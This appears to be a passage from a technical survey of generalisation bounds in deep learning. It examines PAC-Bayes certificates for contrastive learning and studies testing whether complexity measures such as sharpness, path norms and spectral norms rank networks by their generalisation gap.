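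Li and colleagues also prove that the contrastive loss is consistent for retrieval. They score an encoder by how often it ranks a relevant item above an irrelevant one, counting ties as half. The encoder falls short of the best possible score by at most a constant times the square root of its excess contrastive loss. That excess is measured against the best scoring function of any kind, so the guarantee is weak if no encoder in the class can come close to that function.

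Classification needs more than this when the positives are two views of one image rather than independent draws from a class. An encoder could give all views of an image the same features and spread the images evenly, regardless of class. Its contrastive loss would be low, but its features would be useless for classification. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning*, account for this with a term called the internal discrepancy, which is the average distance between the mean features of an input's positives and the mean features of its class. It is zero under Arora and colleagues' assumption, because the positives are then ordinary members of the class. For the useless encoder, with features of norm 1, it is close to 1, because the class means are close to zero.

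Wang and colleagues' bound on the classification loss holds without assumptions about the data, but a practitioner can't compute it from unlabelled data alone because its discrepancy term is defined using the classes.

### PAC-Bayes certificates for SimCLR

SimCLR, a widely used form of contrastive training, makes two random views of each image in a batch of m and uses the other images in the batch as negatives. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and divides every score by a temperature T. A low temperature puts more weight on the negatives closest to the anchor.

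The shared negatives make the loss harder to certify, because each image affects the loss of every other image in its batch. van Elst and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Tight PAC-Bayesian Risk Certificates for Contrastive Learning*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 250. They used 80% of the training images for the prior, which left 10,000 for the bound. Those images make only 40 independent batches, and treating each batch as one example gives a loose certificate. Their two theorems give tighter certificates from the same 10,000 images.

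The first theorem uses the fact that no single image matters much. Replacing one image changes its own loss by at most 4/T and the loss of each of its 249 neighbours by at most ln((249 + e^(2/T))/250). Let C be the sum of these 250 limits. The average loss over n images changes by at most C/n, which is all that McDiarmid's inequality requires. Using that inequality in the PAC-Bayes proof gives

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + C · √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

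where L(Q) and L̂(Q) are the posterior's average contrastive loss on new data and on the sample. The trained prior keeps the KL at about 13 nats, so the square root is about 0.036. C is 10.3 at temperature 1 and about 1,140 at temperature 0.2. The bound therefore adds 0.37 to the loss in the first case and 41 in the second.

The second theorem is better at low temperatures. For a given anchor, the 249 negatives are independent, so by Hoeffding's inequality the sum of their exponentials is probably close to its expected value. Replacing the sum with this value plus an allowance leaves a loss that depends only on the anchor and its positive. These losses are independent, so the kl form of the PAC-Bayes theorem applies. However, the training loss in the bound must also include an allowance. At temperature 0.2, this allowance is about 70 times the largest possible exponential for the positive,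 so the bound is at least ln 71 ≈ 4.3 for any encoder.

The next table gives the results at 96% confidence. The second column is the lowest loss any encoder could have, reached when both views of every image are at the same point and the images in a batch are spread as far apart as possible. The last column is an earlier PAC-Bayes bound by Nozawa and colleagues, which uses an f-divergence, another measure of distance between distributions.

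| Temperature | Lowest possible loss | Test loss | First theorem | Second theorem | f-divergence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.52 | 4.945 | 5.203 | 5.537 | 27.03 |
| 0.7 | 4.10 | 4.640 | 5.328 | 5.491 | 30.14 |
| 0.5 | 3.54 | 4.257 | 6.269 | 5.492 | 33.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 2.708 | 43.779 | 6.223 | 48.47 |

van Elst and Ghoshdastidar call their certificates non-vacuous, and they are far below the earlier bound. The right comparison, however, is with a collapsed encoder. All its scores are equal, so its loss is ln 250 ≈ 5.52 at every temperature, and we know this without any data. At temperature 1, the certificate of 5.203 is 0.32 below this value. Only about 1.0 separates a collapsed encoder from a perfect one, so the certificate guarantees about a third of the possible improvement, while the encoder achieves 58% of it on test images. At 0.5, the better certificate is only 0.03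 below the collapsed value. At 0.2, where the encoder's features gave the most accurate classifiers, both certificates are worse than collapse and therefore vacuous.

Fresh data are easy to get because the contrastive loss needs no labels. Suppose an encoder, fixed before the new images are drawn, has an average loss of 2.71 at temperature 0.2 on a million unlabelled images, split into 4,000 independent batches of 250. The loss on each batch is between 0 and 15.5, so Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.30 to give an upper bound of about 3.0 on the expected loss, at 95% confidence. This is well below 5.52, the loss of an encoder that maps every image to the same point.

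### Certifying how often a negative comes closer

van Elst and Ghoshdastidar also certify the contrastive zero–one risk, which is the probability that a random negative has a higher score with the anchor than the positive has. Replacing one image changes the average by at most 2/n at any temperature, so the first theorem works with C = 2. At temperature 1, the test risk is 6.0% and the certificate is 12.9%. At 0.2, they are 2.0% and 9.3%. The second theorem gives a looser certificate of 36.7% at temperature 1, although the paper's text describes it as the tighter of the two.

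These certificates are well below the 50% risk of random features, but a collapsed encoder would have a risk of zero. Its scores are all tied, and the definition counts an error only if the negative's score is strictly higher. Counting ties as errors would fix this, and the proof would still work.

### What the certificates imply for a classifier

To connect the contrastive loss to classification, van Elst and Ghoshdastidar extend a bound by Bao and colleagues to SimCLR. They assume that both views of an image belong to the same class, not that they are independent draws from it. For ten equal classes and batches of 250, one form of their bound on the best linear head's cross-entropy is

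σ/T + contrastive loss + ln( 10·cosh²(1/T) / 249 )

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine and σ is the average distance between an image's features and the mean of its class. Since cosh²(1/T) grows very quickly as T falls, a second form, meant for low temperatures, multiplies the whole expression by T and adds a constant.

The bound is 4.03 at temperature 0.7 and 4.61 at 0.2. At 0.2, the version by Bao and colleagues gives 12.59. All three values are vacuous because they exceed ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the cross-entropy of guessing uniformly among ten classes. The linear heads' measured cross-entropies were 1.84 and 1.75. The published bounds also use the measured test loss, and replacing it with the certified contrastive loss would raise them to about 4.7 and 5.3.

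A better encoder wouldn't solve the problem at these temperatures. Suppose an encoder sends every image of a class to one point and places the ten points as far apart as possible. The formula still gives about 2.6 at temperature 0.7 and 3.8 at 0.2, although a linear head could classify every image correctly.

The distance σ depends on class means, so computing the bound requires labels, and a practitioner with labels can get a much better certificate. At temperature 0.2, a linear head on the encoder's full features classified 72.8% of images correctly. If a practitioner measured the same accuracy on 10,000 fresh labelled images, the kl test-set bound would limit the error to 28.3%.

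## Testing whether a bound predicts which networks generalise

A vacuous bound can still be useful if it is larger for networks that generalise worse. Someone choosing between two architectures, or trying to understand why one does better, may only need the bound to rank them correctly.

### Comparing two rankings

Testing how well a bound ranks networks involves training many of them, measuring each one's generalisation gap on test data, and computing the bound for each. A pair of networks agrees if the one with the larger bound also has the larger gap. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the share of all pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for a bound unrelated to the gap.

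Suppose a practitioner trains six networks, with two depths and three learning rates, and gets these results in percentage points:

| | Low learning rate | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | gap 20, bound 500 | gap 18, bound 600 | gap 16, bound 700 |
| 8 layers | gap 10, bound 100 | gap 8, bound 200 | gap 6, bound 300 |

Of the 15 pairs, the bound correctly orders the nine that compare networks of different depths and misorders the six that compare networks of the same depth, so τ = (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. Despite the positive τ, a practitioner who used the bound to choose a learning rate would pick the worst one at either depth.

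Jiang and colleagues therefore also compute τ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting, and average the results over the settings to get Ψ. In the example, τ is 1 for depth and −1 for the learning rate, so Ψ is 0. In their experiments, a measure based on each network's depth and otherwise random would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

### Thousands of convolutional networks

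Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values of seven settings: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Repeat runs and a second data set, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to over 10,000.

Every network was trained until its loss fell to about the same low value. With a fixed number of training steps, some networks would have fit the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the ranking.

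They compared about 40 measures, some taken from bounds (often without the constants) and some from empirical observations. This is a selection of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| PAC-Bayes, prior centred on zero | 0.293 | 0.360 |
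| Norm of all the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

A τ of −0.537 means that the spectral-norm bound ordered about 77% of pairs of networks wrongly. Deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps in this collection, but the bound usually grew with depth because it includes a factor for every layer. More dropout also tended to narrow the gap while increasing the norms. Distance from the starting weights predicted the gap less well than the norm of the weights, contrary to theories that networks generalise better when they stay close to their starting weights.

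The best measure, sharpness, is based on the largest change to the weights, relative to their size, that keeps the training error below 10% even in the most damaging direction. The smaller this change, the sharper the solution. Sharpness ordered about 74% of pairs of networks correctly. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) point out in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* that no rigorous theorem explains its success.

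The last row of the table shows how much of the ranking a rough estimate can recover. A held-out set would recover more, since an estimate of a 10% error rate from 10,000 images has a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues exclude validation data because they want to explain generalisation. They describe Ψ as only a small step towards identifying causes, and they tested only fairly small convolutional networks on two image data sets.

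### Averages and worst cases

Ψ is still an average, so good results in some settings can hide failures in others. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst prediction.

The study compares pairs of configurations that differ in one setting, such as two layers versus three. Dziugaite and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds for each configuration, which gives 100 pairs of networks per comparison. The sign-error is the share of pairs for which the measure changes in the opposite direction to the generalisation gap. Pairs with a larger difference in the gap count for more. They discarded comparisons in which the gap changed by less than the random variation between runs.

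Across 24 measures and 1.6 million pairs from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, every measure had at least one comparison with a sign-error of 100%. This is a harsh test, because a measure that fails once among thousands of comparisons gets the same worst-case score as one that always fails. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also looked at each setting separately:

- **Sample size.** Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms rose instead, mostly for shallow, narrow networks.
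- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when the depth went from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the noise filter, because widening these networks hardly changed the gap. All the measures had a worst-case sign-error close to 100% on the rest.
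- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

The two studies aren't directly comparable, because most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout and Dziugaite and colleagues' did not, and Jiang and colleagues did not filter out noise. But both found that path norms and some PAC-Bayes measures did well on average and that spectral norms did poorly.

Dziugaite and colleagues also show that a norm can predict the risk without causing it. A support vector machine picks the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its risk is at most about the norm of that vector times the largest input norm, divided by n. Halving the weights after training changes neither the predictions nor the risk, but it halves the value of the formula, which is no longer valid because some margins are now below 1. The norm is informative only because of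 how the training rule chose the weights.

### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call a measure fragile if it changes a lot when a small adjustment to training barely affects the test error. They trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST and computed its path norm. Only the optimiser and the learning rate changed between runs:

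| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm with few examples | As the sample grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | about 100,000 | falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | about 0.1 | changes direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | 100,000 to 1 million | falls by four orders of magnitude |

Test error was similar in all three cases, but the path norm differed, even after dividing it by the margin. Whether the path norm rose or fell with label noise also depended on the learning rate. As Zhang and Louis randomised more labels under SGD, it fell at a learning rate of 0.001 but rose at 0.1.

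Complexity measures can also keep changing after a network reaches 100% training accuracy. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm kept rising after that point, while with SGD it slowly fell. The test error stayed similar in size in both runs.

One objection is that different optimisers find different functions, so a good measure should reflect the difference. Networks with similar test errors can still compute different functions, because two networks that are each wrong on 8% of inputs can disagree on up to 16%. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the function changes, and they also give an example in which the function stays the same.

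In a network with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant can leave every output unchanged. For such networks, Li and Arora prove that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay produces the same function at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitably adjusted weight decay. After t steps, the weights in the second run are α^(−t) times as large, for a constant α slightly below 1. With α = 0.9995, they are about 22,000 times as large after 20,000 steps. Any measure that uses the raw size of the weights grows too, and normalised margins shrink because the same raw margins are divided by a larger weight size. For batch normalisation, Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by merging the normalisation into the weights before computing the measure.

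Zhang and Louis compared measures by taking pairs of runs with nearly equal test error and computing the typical factor by which each measure differed between them. Products of spectral or Frobenius norms varied by far the most. A measure that doesn't vary isn't necessarily good, since the number of weights didn't vary at all but ranked networks worse than chance in Jiang and colleagues' study.

A stable measure can also fail to reflect differences in test error. The PAC-Bayes measure with a prior centred on zero varied less than path norms, but its values for ResNet-50 were nearly identical on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were clearly different.

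Zhang and Louis make a similar criticism of the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, which are among the tightest available. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the description length of the compressed network hardly changed with the number of training examples. The compressed network's training error, which was large and grew with the sample, tracked the test error. The description length stayed flat partly because of the method, since a fixed number of coordinates rounded to a few shared values takes about the same number of bits however many examples the network is trained on. The bound is still valid, but its complexity term doesn't reflect what the network gains from more data.

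They want anyone who proposes a new measure to report how it changes with the optimiser and learning rate, with harder data, and with further training after the network fits its training data.

### What a good bound should track

Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven properties that a good bound should have. Four concern trends: the bound should rise and fall with the true error when the data get harder, the sample grows, the architecture changes or the optimiser changes. The other three are that it should be close to the true error, cheap to compute and rigorous. This is how they score the main families, with "mixed" for incomplete or conflicting evidence:

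| Property | Rademacher | Norms and margins | PAC-Bayes with weight noise | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder data or noisier labels | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Sample size | no | mixed | yes | yes |
| Architecture | no | mixed | mixed | yes |
| Optimiser | no | mixed | yes | no |
| Close to the true error | no | no | mixed | yes |
| Cheap to compute | yes | yes | mixed | mixed |
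| Rigorous | yes | yes | mixed | mixed |

Rademacher complexity fails to reflect label noise because it doesn't depend on the labels. It also usually shrinks like 1/√n, whereas test error falls at a rate that depends on the data set. Norm-based bounds reflect label noise better because margins are smaller when the labels are random. Zhang and Louis later found that one PAC-Bayes measure barely distinguished three data sets, so the scores for PAC-Bayes now look too generous.

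The last column is Valle-Pérez and Louis's own bound. Draw a network's weights at random, without looking at the data, and let p be the probability that it classifies all n training examples correctly. This probability is called the marginal likelihood. For a network drawn at random from those that fit the sample, with two classes,

−ln(1 − error) < ( ln(1/p) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/δ′) ) / (n − 1)

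where δ is the failure probability for the sample and δ′ the one for the draw of the network. With 50,000 examples, p = e^(−5,000) and 5% for each failure probability, the error is at most 9.5%.

The bound responds to label noise because p depends on the labels. There are 2^n ways to label n examples with two classes, and their probabilities add up to 1, so on average p is 2^(−n). For random labels, the bound is therefore typically at least about 50%, which is the true error.

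Zhang and Louis tested whether a bound predicts generalisation on MNIST with a fully connected network, which treats all pixels alike. When they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the test error stayed at about 3% and the bound at 14.2%. When they shuffled each image differently, which destroys the signal, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%.

But p depends only on the architecture and the data, so the bound has the same value for every optimiser and can't rank networks that differ only in how they were trained. Valle-Pérez and Louis estimate p by treating the network as infinitely wide, and their theorem covers a randomly drawn network rather than the one trained by gradient descent. The reported values are therefore estimates, not guaranteed bounds for trained networks.

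### Breaking up the classes

A ranking experiment can't show whether a property causes good generalisation or only accompanies it. Göring and colleagues tried to settle this for class geometry, the tendency of images from the same class to have similar features, by changing that geometry directly.

One penalty drove the test accuracy of six-layer SVHN networks towards 10% while training accuracy stayed near 100%. For every pair of training images from the same class, it takes the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors at each hidden layer, squares it and averages the results. The penalty is near zero when the feature vectors of same-class images are nearly perpendicular. It doesn't directly restrict the network's outputs, so the network can still fit every training label. Test accuracy collapsed with each of the four activation functions tested.

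This shows that a network can fit the true labels perfectly and still learn almost nothing that carries over to new images. The outcome wasn't inevitable, because feature vectors from one class could share a small component that the head uses, while the rest of each vector points in its own direction. A cosine of 0.05 between such vectors adds only 0.0025 to the penalty. Training didn't produce a solution of this kind that generalised.

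The evidence that class geometry itself was the cause is weaker. Göring and colleagues measure this geometry by the error of a nearest-neighbour rule on held-out images, which is the first term of their certificate. This is also a test error, so its rise alongside the network's error shows only that two classifiers using the same features got worse together. When the two errors rose, and how closely they tracked each other, also differed between activation functions.

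The penalty may also have harmed the network in other ways. Jiang and colleagues warn against testing a measure by adding it to the training loss, because this can change the optimisation in ways unrelated to the measure. Here, pushing same-class images apart at every layer also discourages the network from using any strong feature those images share, which it may need to recognise new ones. A useful control would apply an equally strong penalty to pairs chosen regardless of class. If test accuracy collapsed there too, the effect would not be specific to class geometry.
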